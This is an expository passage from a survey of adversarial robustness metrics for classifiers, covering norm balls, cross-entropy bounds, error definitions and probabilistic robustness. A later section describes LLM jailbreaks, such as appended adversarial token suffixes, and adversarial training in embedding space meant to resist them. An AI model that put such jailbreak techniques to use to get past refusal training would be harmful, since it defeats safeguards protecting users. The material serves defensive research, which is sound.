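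B has the lower adversarial error for budgets from 0.1 up to 0.4, and A has the lower error from 0.4 up to 0.9. Outside that range they tie. A has the larger mean radius because it still classifies half its inputs correctly under attack over a wide range of budgets, but this does not help against an attacker limited to 0.3. If one classifier's curve never falls below the other's, the mean radius and the adversarial error cannot rank the two classifiers in opposite orders at any budget.

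Bastani and colleagues add a second measure, "adversarial severity", which is the mean radius among inputs whose radius is at most ε. At ε = 0.5, the severity is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. A fails less often than B, but a much smaller change is enough where it does fail. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases and use severity to distinguish between networks with similar frequencies.

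Trained networks show the same reversals. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several small CIFAR-10 networks under the l-infinity norm. At a budget of 1/255, an adversarially trained network had an error of 38%, against 43% for one trained with a different robust loss. At 4/255 the order reversed, with errors of 68% and 57%, and at 8/255 the gap was wider, with errors of 92% and 73%. All three budgets are within the range typically tested on CIFAR-10, which went up to 10/255. Yet of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget.

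Testing at a few more budgets does not fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two lists of budgets with none in common, one can construct a data distribution and two classifiers where one classifier does better at every budget on the first list and worse at every budget on the second. They also found that the curves of some networks bend near the budget used in training. This may mean that training pushed the decision boundary only just past that distance, in which case a test at the training budget would overstate the network's robustness.

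The rankings of larger and more recent networks also change with the budget. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues estimated full curves for 30 networks built to resist attacks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. As the l2 budget varied, 17 of the CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under the l-infinity norm, all the ImageNet networks moved by at least two places. Some of these moves may reflect small differences, because the curves bunch together at very large budgets, where few networks classify anything correctly.

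Two CIFAR-10 networks show the same pattern as A and B. The first was trained against l-infinity attacks alone, and the second against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together. At the standard l2 budget of 0.5, the first had a robust accuracy of 70.3% and the second 58.9%. To compare whole curves, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each one by the area for a hypothetical defence that matches the best of the tested networks on every image. The first network scored 59.5% and the second 60.4%, so the second has a slightly larger mean radius despite its lower accuracy at the standard budget.

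Scionis and colleagues rank networks by this area because it avoids having to choose a budget. They acknowledge that it does not show whether a network resists small changes or large ones. Using the area is still a choice about budgets, because it effectively gives them all equal weight, including those that no attacker of interest would use.

The mean can also improve when a classifier gets worse on difficult inputs. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies classifiers that add random noise to many copies of an input and take a majority vote. The share of votes for the winning label gives a certified radius, a distance within which a proof rules out errors with high confidence. A unanimous vote over more copies certifies a larger radius.

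One comparison uses two such classifiers on data with two equally common labels. The first gives the same answer for every input, so it is wrong half the time. The second labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly, so its majority vote is always correct. With 50 copies per input, the average certified radius is 0.565 for the first and 0.544 for the second. With 100 copies, the second has the larger average, 0.756 compared with 0.750. From 200 copies on, the first always has the larger average.

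Sun and colleagues found that methods that improved the average certified radius did so by making easy inputs even safer, and did worse than plain training with noise on hard ones. They set a new record for the average on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training and giving more weight to easy ones. They recommend that the field stop using the average certified radius.

### What a low cross-entropy guarantees

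The adversarial error is one point on the robustness curve. Adversarial risk under cross-entropy depends on the classifier's confidence as well as on the radii, so it can't be read off the curve, but it gives an upper bound on the adversarial error.

Every wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, because the correct label then has a probability of at most one half. If a ball contains an error, the largest cross-entropy in it is therefore at least $\log 2$. Dividing by $\log 2$ and averaging over the data gives

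$$\text{adversarial error}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\log 2}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f,x',y)\Big]$$

where $L$ is cross-entropy. An adversarial cross-entropy of 0.01 guarantees an adversarial error of at most 1.4%, and a value of 0.1 guarantees at most 14%. At 0.35 the limit is about 50%, and from 0.693 upwards the bound is no help, because an error rate can never exceed 100% anyway.

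A nearly vanishing adversarial risk guarantees that a model is robust to the attacks the risk covers on nearly every input. Mądry and colleagues call such a model perfectly robust, but a risk of 0.001 still allows about one input in 700 to have a misclassified point within its epsilon ball.

The bound also sets a minimum adversarial cross-entropy for a given adversarial error. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the strongest CIFAR-10 network in Robey and colleagues' comparison to 70.69%, so that network's adversarial error is at least 29.31% and its adversarial cross-entropy is at least 0.203. Even an exact analysis of its cross-entropy therefore could not have shown that the network was close to fully robust.

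When adversarial cross-entropy is moderate, the classifier with the lower value can have the higher adversarial error. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of two numbers. The first is always $y$. The second is $10y$ for 90% of inputs and $0.2y$ for the other 10%. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.5.

Classifiers C and D are both always right on unaltered inputs. C's score is 0.4 times the first number. The attacker can reduce its margin from 0.4 to 0.2 on every input, which never changes the predicted label but gives a loss of 0.598. D's score is 0.5 times the second number. On nine tenths of inputs, its worst margin is 4.75 and the loss is 0.009. On the remaining tenth, the attacker can reduce the margin from 0.1 to −0.15, which changes the predicted label and gives a loss of 0.771.

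| Measure at ε = 0.5 | C | C with its score multiplied by 100 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial error | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial cross-entropy | 0.598 | 0.000000002 | 0.085 |
| Limit on the error implied by the cross-entropy | 0.863 | 0.000000003 | 0.122 |
| Mean radius | 1 | 1 | 9.02 |

D has about a seventh of C's adversarial cross-entropy and nine times its mean radius, yet an attacker with this budget can fool D on a tenth of inputs and C on none. C's cross-entropy is higher only because its predictions have low confidence. Multiplying its score by 100 leaves every label and radius unchanged but reduces its cross-entropy almost to zero, below D's. Since rescaling the scores doesn't affect the adversarial error, one can often tighten the limit by using whichever scale gives the smallest cross-entropy.

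Counting inputs before averaging can also give a tighter limit. The share of inputs whose adversarial cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$ is an upper limit on the adversarial error, and it never exceeds the average divided by $\log 2$. Here the share is 0 for C and 0.1 for D, which are the exact adversarial errors. With two labels, the share is always exact if ties count as errors. With more labels, it can be too high because a correct answer can have a loss above $\log 2$, as in the ten-label example.

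### Whether surrogate losses void all guarantees

A training method that minimises the exact adversarial cross-entropy also minimises an upper bound on the adversarial error, so if it brings the cross-entropy close to zero, the error must be close to zero too. This contradicts Robey and colleagues' claim that training on a surrogate voids all guarantees. Elsewhere in the same paper, they call minimising an upper bound a principled approach for the defender.

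Their version of the bound also omits the factor of $\log 2$. They state that the 0-1 loss never exceeds the surrogate and list cross-entropy as an example. With natural logarithms this is false, since an example misclassified by a narrow margin has a 0-1 loss of 1 but a cross-entropy of about 0.69. Dividing the cross-entropy by $\log 2$, or equivalently using base-2 logarithms, corrects the statement without affecting the rest of their argument.

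*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which includes this work as a chapter, still says the surrogate approach has "a fundamental flaw". Theorists have proved a narrower version of this criticism. A loss is *adversarially consistent* if driving the adversarial surrogate risk to its lowest possible value always drives the adversarial error to its lowest too. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proves that no convex loss based on the margin has this property, which rules out the logistic loss and most others in common use. The logistic loss does have the corresponding property in ordinary classification.

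A small example shows how it fails. Inputs appear at two points within ε of each other, and a fair coin decides the label at each. The best classifier gives the same answer everywhere and is wrong half the time, whatever the attacker does. Another classifier gives a small positive score $t$ at one point, $-t$ at the other, and scores in between everywhere else. For either label, the attacker can move the input to the point where this classifier gives the wrong answer, so its adversarial error is 1.

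The logistic loss barely reflects this difference. The second classifier's adversarial loss is always $\log(1+e^{t})$, which is 0.698 for $t=0.01$ and approaches 0.693 as $t$ shrinks. No classifier can get below 0.693 on these data, because a confident score raises the loss more when it disagrees with the coin flip than it lowers the loss when it agrees. Shrinking $t$ therefore brings the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the adversarial error stays at 1, twice its minimum.

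According to *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), this is the only way consistency can fail. Write $\phi(m)$ for the loss at margin $m$. For the class of losses that paper studies, the loss is adversarially consistent exactly when

$$\min_{s}\;\tfrac12\big[\phi(s)+\phi(-s)\big] < \phi(0)$$

where the minimum also allows for scores that grow without limit. In words, when the label is a coin toss, committing to one side must cost less on average than a score of zero. A convex loss can never satisfy this, since the average of its values at $s$ and $-s$ is at least its value at the midpoint. Some non-convex losses do, and they push scores away from zero, where a tiny change could flip the label.

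These results are consistent with the bound. In the coin example, the lowest possible surrogate risk is $\log 2$, the value at which the bound stops limiting the error. If some classifier can bring the adversarial cross-entropy close to zero, then minimizing it also brings the adversarial error close to zero. The trouble arises only in problems where even the best classifier has a substantial adversarial loss, which may well include most real ones.

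It is less clear how often the failure matters there. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) links the failure for convex losses to data distributions with more than one essentially different best classifier. The coin example is one such distribution, since always answering +1 and always answering −1 are equally good. It is also an extreme case, because its labels carry no information.

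The guarantee assumes that training finds the maximum loss in every ball. If the attack misses the maximum, the measured loss is too low, and dividing it by $\log 2$ does not give a valid upper bound. In practice, this weakens the guarantee more than the choice of surrogate does, because a low training loss may only mean that the attack was weak.

### Between the average and the worst case

Uesato and colleagues treat adversarial risk as a stand-in for the worst-case risk, the largest loss over every input that can occur. The three quantities should come in a fixed order:

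$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[L(f,x,y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x'\in N_\varepsilon(x)} L(f,x',y)\Big] \;\le\; \sup_{(x,y)\in\text{supp}(\mathcal{D})} L(f,x,y)$$

Here $N_\varepsilon(x)$ is the neighbourhood that the attacker may search, and $\text{supp}(\mathcal{D})$ is the support of the data distribution, roughly the set of input-label pairs that can occur. The ImageNet network mentioned earlier illustrates the order, with an estimated ordinary error of 0.25, an estimated adversarial error of 0.464 and a worst-case error of 1. Any classifier that gets even one possible input wrong has a worst-case error of 1, so this measure cannot separate a good network from a poor one.

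The first inequality always holds, because the unaltered input belongs to its own neighbourhood. The second holds under Uesato and colleagues' definition, which differs from the usual one. Their neighbourhood contains only points within ε of $x$ that are also in the support, and they assume that the correct label is the same throughout. Every altered input could therefore have occurred with that label, so its loss cannot exceed the worst-case risk. Adversarial risk is thus a lower bound on the worst-case risk, which can be high even when adversarial risk is low.

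The second inequality can fail with the full epsilon ball, as it does for classifier D. D correctly classifies every input that can occur, so its worst-case error over the support is 0. Its adversarial error is 0.1, because the attacker can change the input (1, 0.2) to (1, −0.3), which the data distribution never produces. If the attacker had to stay within the support, it could not change any input and D's adversarial error would be 0, because the nearest alternative with the same label is almost 10 away.

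Most experiments use the full ball, whichever definition the paper gives. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, repeat the definition restricted to the support, but then test an ImageNet network on l-infinity balls with a budget of 16/255. The attacks of Uesato and colleagues also limit only the size of the change. Nobody has a usable description of which images can occur, so an attack cannot check whether an image is outside the support. Published adversarial errors may therefore include failures on images that no camera would produce, although an attacker who can edit the file directly could submit them.

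## Choosing the neighbourhood and what counts as an error in it

Adversarial risk uses the original label $y$ for every input in the ball, because a test set contains labels only for the original inputs. Whether $y$ is correct throughout the ball depends on the norm and on ε. If $y$ is wrong for some inputs in the ball, a classifier can label them correctly and still be counted as making an error.

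### Three ways to count an error

Here $c(x)$ is the true label of any input $x$, whether or not a test set contains it. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions they found in the literature by what each compares with $f(x')$, the classifier's output at the altered input $x'$.

| Definition | $x'$ is an error if | Other name |
|---|---|---|
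| Corrupted-instance | $f(x')\ne c(x)$ | Constant-in-the-ball |
| Error-region | $f(x')\ne c(x')$ | Exact-in-the-ball |
| Prediction-change | $f(x')\ne f(x)$ | |

In each case the risk is the probability that the ball around a random input contains at least one error. The usual formula with the 0-1 loss is the corrupted-instance risk. The names in the last column come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019).

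A one-dimensional example shows how the three differ. Each input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and its true label is "high" above 5 and "low" otherwise. A classifier puts the cutoff at 6 instead, so it is wrong between 5 and 6 and has an ordinary error of 0.1. The attacker can move the number by up to 0.5.

Under the corrupted-instance definition, the inputs between 5 and 6 are already errors. The attacker can also move any input between 6 and 6.5 down to 6, where the classifier answers "low". The errors therefore cover 1.5 units out of 10, a risk of 0.15. Under the error-region definition, the attacker needs to reach a point between 5 and 6, where the classifier disagrees with the truth. This is possible from anywhere between 4.5 and 6.5, so the risk is 0.20. The classifier's answer changes only at 6, so the attacker can change it only for inputs between 5.5 and 6.5, and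 the prediction-change risk is 0.10.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Corrupted-instance | Error-region | Prediction-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 5 (perfect) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cutoff at 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Always "high" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 |

The perfect classifier has a positive adversarial risk under the usual definition. If the attacker moves 5.2 to 4.8, the classifier outputs "low", which is correct for 4.8, but the formula counts it as an error because the label of 5.2 is "high". Only the error-region definition gives a perfect classifier a risk of zero in every problem. Under the prediction-change definition, a classifier that ignores its input gets the best score, even though it is wrong half the time.

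The anomaly grows with the budget. At ε = 3, the perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.6, so always answering "high" is now better. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the limit where the ball covers the whole input space. A constant classifier then minimises the corrupted-instance risk, while the true labelling minimises the error-region risk. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example where a budget of one bit is enough to give even the true labelling a corrupted-instance risk of 1. Inputs are strings of bits, and the label says whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, so flipping any bit in those positions changes the true label.

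The usual definition can also be too lenient. In the example, if an attacker moves 4.7 to 5.2, the classifier with its cutoff at 6 still answers "low". That answer is wrong for 5.2, but it matches the original label, so it doesn't count as an error under this definition. If the only inputs were 4.7 and 10, each occurring half the time, this classifier would have a corrupted-instance risk of 0 and an error-region risk of 0.5.

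Diochnos and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in a standard problem from learning theory. A rule outputs "yes" when every switch on its list is on, and inputs are random settings of the switches. Suppose the true rule lists four switches, and the learned rule lists those four and 36 others. An attacker has to flip about 20 switches on average to change the learned rule's answer, but only about two to make it wrong, because turning on the four that matter makes the true answer "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no". Under the corrupted-instance definition the average is about 19, so the fixed label makes this rule look far more robust than it is.

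Both groups therefore prefer the error-region definition. It suits theorists, who can assume a true labelling and let a learning algorithm query it. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) adopts it because many inputs in the problems it studies lie near the boundary between labels, where a fixed label is least plausible. Experiments on photographs keep the label fixed because nobody can compute $c(x')$ at the millions of altered images an attack passes through. If the true label is constant throughout every ball, the first two definitions agree, and all three agree if the classifier is also right on every unaltered input.

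Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a compromise. They choose a reference classifier, such as a human observer, and count a change as adversarial only if the reference label stays the same and the classifier being tested goes from right to wrong. For the cutoff at 6, only the inputs between 6 and 6.5 qualify, so the adversarial risk is 0.05 on top of the ordinary error of 0.1. A perfect classifier has an adversarial risk of zero. This definition still doesn't count the move from 4.7 to 5.2, and it requires reference labels across the whole ball.

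### How large a ball can keep its label

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 in the l-infinity norm lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The same grey image therefore lies in the ball around every image. A classifier can give it only one label, and with ten equally common classes that label is wrong for 90% of the original images. So no classifier can have an adversarial error below 90%, which is the error of a classifier that gives every image the same label.

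Smaller budgets can cause the same problem for particular pairs of images. If no pixel value differs by more than 2ε between an image of a cat and an image of a truck, the image halfway between them lies in both balls, and every classifier fails on at least one of the two. To rule this out, ε has to be less than half the distance between the closest inputs with different labels.

Suggala and colleagues tested budgets below and above that limit. Their inputs were points spread evenly over two squares with a gap of 2 between them. Points in the right-hand square had the label +1 with probability 0.7, and points in the left-hand square had it with probability 0.3, so no classifier could have an ordinary error below 0.3. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 points to minimise a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial loss. For l-infinity budgets up to 1, half the gap, the ordinary error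 stayed at 0.3. Above 1, it could rise, but only if the adversarial loss had enough weight.

For photographs, nobody knows how wide the gap is. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work showing that a pattern of size 16/255 can make a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, and that noise of size 25/255 can reliably mislead people who label CIFAR-10 images. These sizes are about two and three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The examples suggest but don't prove that 8/255 is safe for most images, and some defences have aimed at 32/255.

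No simple norm matches how people see differences between images, so switching to another norm doesn't solve the problem. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes its appearance but is a large change in all the usual norms. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change with an l2 norm of 19 replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is imperceptible. Any l2 ball around the original picture that is large enough to include that noise also includes the pineapple picture.

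They argue that a suitable distance would have to place every input closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. Anyone who had such a distance could classify perfectly with one labelled example per class, by giving each new input the label of the nearest example. Finding the distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem. With any other distance, some choices of ε are both too small to cover all the harmless changes to an image and too large to exclude the ones that alter its label.

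### When the classifier should have changed its answer

Tramèr and colleagues use the term *invariance-based adversarial example* for an input altered in a way that changes its true label but not the classifier's output. The move from 4.7 to 5.2 was an example. These errors occur because the classifier is not sensitive enough to relevant changes, unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which result from too much sensitivity to irrelevant ones.

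The researchers wrote an algorithm to alter MNIST test images so that people would read them as different digits. For each test image, it searches the training images of other digits, rotates and shifts them slightly, and picks the closest match. It then alters the test image towards that match while staying within the epsilon ball. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label different from the original.

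| l-infinity budget | Success rate, algorithm | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A version that instead limited the number of altered pixels succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

A proof guarantees that one network gives the test-set label everywhere within 0.4 of at least 87% of MNIST test images. On 100 images that the algorithm altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof correctly bounds the corrupted-instance error at 13%, but the error-region risk on the handmade images is at least 88% because people no longer see the original digit in most of them.

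Networks trained to resist larger changes did worse on these images. Among images whose label people had changed at a budget of 0.3, a network with no defence matched the new label 33% of the time, and one trained against l-infinity attacks of that size never matched it. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers trained networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than a network with no defence.

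A network trained on MNIST can learn to ignore changes that turn a 3 into a 5 and still score well on the test set, because the digits are centred and straightened, so the ambiguous shapes in between rarely occur. The data also contain shortcuts that remain useful under large perturbations. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, although it has little to do with what makes a shape an 8. Rotating and shifting the training images weakened such shortcuts and brought the networks' predictions closer to the human labels, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

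The MNIST budgets are around ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so these numbers don't carry over to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained networks to withstand such large changes, and they expected the same trade-off on other tasks once such training became possible there. A low adversarial risk at a budget people have not checked may be a sign of this second kind of failure.

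### Whether an attacker would stay inside the ball

Even if every label in the ball were right, the ball might not include the changes an attacker would actually make. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty papers on defences. Nearly all of them assumed that the attacker starts with a random test image and can change it only within a norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case.

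People who stream a boxing match illegally crop or re-film it, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers build images from scratch. In an example the field often uses, an attacker adds subtle noise to a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but the same attacker could knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. This would take four attempts on average against the ImageNet network that labels 75.0% of unaltered images correctly, and fewer if a defence raised the error rate on unaltered images.

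Two cruder attacks succeeded against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its l-infinity budget of 0.3. The first altered only the background, leaving the digit and a thin border around it intact, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. The second drew a line across the image at a random angle, and it took a median of six tries to cause a mistake. People can still read the digits in both cases, but the changes are far outside the ball.

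Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both this critique and the work on 3s and 7s, disagreed with his colleagues in the same paper about how to weigh errors. He thought that a random test set is also a poor model of deployment, and that it matters whether an attacker can easily find an error, repeat it and use it against other classifiers. He suggested choosing between classifiers by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one published comparison, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs. Goodfellow also defended the study of small perturbations as basic research that might help with security later.

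Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm ball as a toy problem and hoped that solutions to it would carry over to harder problems. It caught on because anyone could score a defence by assuming that points near a labelled example share its label. Gilmer and colleagues object that the best defences optimise the toy measure directly and have not carried over.

The critique undermines conclusions drawn from a low adversarial risk more than those drawn from a high one. An attacker who can edit an image file freely can make every change in the ball, and so can use any error found there. But a lack of errors in the ball doesn't show that the model can handle cropping, drawn lines or fallen signs. An attacker who can only alter a physical object may not be able to use the errors in the ball, because a camera may not reproduce a precise change to each pixel.

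### When one rare point decides

Another objection is that a maximum ignores how common errors are within the ball, since one misclassified point counts as much as a ball full of them. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) proposes measuring the probability that the classifier keeps its answer when random noise alters the input. Adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is below 1.

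Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), define a scale that joins the two extremes. They draw the change $\delta$ at random from the ball, for example uniformly, and compute

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(f,x+\delta,y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

before averaging over the data. At $q=1$ this is the mean loss under random changes. As $q$ grows, large losses count for more, and for a continuous loss the limit is the maximum. If one change in a million gives a loss of 10 and all the others give 0.1, the value is 0.10 at $q=1$, 2.5 at $q=10$, 8.7 at $q=100$ and 10 in the limit.

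Simple random sampling gives poor estimates for large $q$, because it seldom hits the few points that dominate the sum. Rice and colleagues use a sampler that starts with random changes and moves gradually towards those with high loss. These are their estimates for three CIFAR-10 networks with an l-infinity budget of 0.03:

| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
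| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained with random noise is best up to $q=10$, and the adversarially trained one is best from $q=100$ onwards. Even at $q=1000$, the estimate for the ordinary network is less than a third of the loss an attack finds.

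A drawback of the scale is that nobody can say what $q=100$ means in practice. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, use a parameter that is easier to interpret. They choose a tolerance $\rho$ and count an input as an error only if the classifier is wrong on more than that share of the ball:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big]>\rho\Big]$$

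For a general loss, one relaxation of adversarial risk replaces the maximum with the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share $\rho$ of the ball. This value is hard to minimise directly, so the training method draws random changes to each image and lowers the average loss over the share $\rho$ of them with the highest loss, which is an upper bound on that value.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column below gives accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps in the direction of higher loss and returns to the ball whenever it leaves.

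| Training | Unaltered images | Images with at least 99% of random changes classified correctly | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Against PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistic method keeps almost all the ordinary accuracy and does best against random changes, but it does not protect against an attacker who searches for harmful ones. By Goodfellow's test, the network trained against PGD gives more correct answers than the probabilistic one once attackers supply more than about 17% of the inputs.

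Even a small tolerance $\rho$ greatly weakens the test for a linear classifier. In an l2 ball with 3,072 dimensions, a random change is almost always nearly parallel to the decision boundary. Only 1% of changes move the input more than about 0.042ε towards the boundary, whereas an attacker can move it the full ε. A classifier can therefore pass the test at $\rho=0.01$ with about a twenty-fourth of the margin it needs against the attacker. Robey and colleagues prove a related result for data from two Gaussian classes. For any fixed $\rho$ above zero, the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows, but the accuracy lost by requiring full adversarial robustness does not.

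Their argument for a tolerance is that a few rare events make worst-case training overcautious. That is reasonable if changes come from dust, sensor noise or compression, but rarity is a weak defence against an attacker. Goodfellow's example is the attack on 3s and 7s, which picks a single point in each ball. That point has no volume, yet it fools most undefended networks. A classifier's protection depends on how hard its errors are to find, and the volume they occupy is a poor guide to that.

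### Balls around text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A token can't be changed by 0.03, so the neighbourhood of a prompt has to be a set of other prompts. The error of most concern here is complying with a harmful request that the model has been trained to refuse, and a prompt that causes this error is called a jailbreak. A common attack adds a string of tokens to the end of the request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible endings of 20 tokens, and an attacker can't move between them by continuous changes.

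Adversarial training on such prompts is slow, because each step requires a fresh search. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) traces how researchers moved the search from tokens to the numbers inside the model. A model first converts each token to a list of numbers called an embedding, and these can change smoothly. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the search for a harmful request $x$ of $n$ tokens as

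$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_1\|_2,\dots,\|\delta_n\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \log p\big(y_{\text{harm}}\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

where $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings and $y_{\text{harm}}$ is the harmful answer the attacker wants. Each token gets its own l2 ball. Training then makes a safe answer more likely at the perturbed embeddings and the harmful one less likely, while a second set of ordinary questions keeps the model useful.

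Later methods also perturb the model's hidden activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one such run, in which perturbations with an l2 norm below 6.0 were applied to the embeddings and to layers 8, 16 and 24. The inner search took 16 PGD steps, and training lasted 500 steps. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the perturbed embeddings and add a second kind of ball, made up of reweighted versions of the training data. The worst-case reweighting gives more weight to the examples where the attack does the most damage.

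A budget of 6.0 for activations is harder to judge than one of 8/255 for pixels, because nobody can look at a perturbed activation and say whether the request still means the same thing. Most points in these balls match no text, so someone who can only type prompts cannot reach them. The balls also leave out many prompts that this person can type. Replacing a word with one whose embedding lies within ε keeps the prompt inside the ball, but adding 20 tokens takes it outside because the prompt's length changes. The largest loss in an embedding ball is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the damage a jailbreak can do.

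Fu and Wang try to explain why the training still helps against jailbreaks. They study a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, with the nonlinear steps removed. Each prompt contains worked examples of a random linear rule, followed by a new input whose value the network must predict. During training, an attacker shifts the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead alters the raw inputs of the last few examples, much as a jailbreak alters the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the resulting error, and this limit falls as ε grows.

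The upper limit on the error also depends on how unevenly the embedding step stretches its inputs in different directions. The researchers therefore added a penalty for uneven stretching to the usual training method and tested it on six language models against six jailbreak attacks. The modified method gave a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and staying useful. This supports the theory's practical advice, but the explanation is less secure than they suggest. The error may not fall when its upper limit does, and the proof covers a linear network doing regression, a task that doesn't involve refusing harmful requests.

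## Estimating the worst-case loss

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact adversarial loss. For a deep network, the maximum is usually out of reach, so researchers bracket it from both sides. Suppose an attack $a$ replaces each input $x$ with some input $a(x)$ from its ball, and a proof shows that the loss in that ball never exceeds $U(x,y)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(f,a(x),y)\big] \;\le\; R_{\text{adv}}(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[U(x,y)\big]$$

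Any attack, however weak, gives a lower bound on the adversarial risk. A certificate, which is a proof that the loss or error cannot exceed a stated value anywhere in the ball, gives an upper bound. For accuracy the bounds reverse, so certified accuracy (the share of inputs that the classifier provably gets right throughout the ball) can't exceed the robust accuracy, which can't exceed the accuracy under attack.

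The worst-case loss is hard to compute exactly because of the way networks are built. Most use ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If we knew which neurons were on and which were off, the network would be a linear function and its worst input would be easy to find. But 300 neurons that can switch on or off within the ball allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, about $10^{90}$. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), cites a proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, and a fast algorithm for this one would lead to fast algorithms for all the others. The result concerns the hardest networks, so it may still be possible to build networks that are easy to check.

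### Following the gradient

Most attacks rely on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The software that trains networks can compute it cheaply. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step and uses only the signs:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f,x,y)\big)$$

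Every value moves by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The same attack defeated the classifier of 3s and 7s. It found the exact worst case there because a linear classifier's gradient keeps the same signs throughout the ball.

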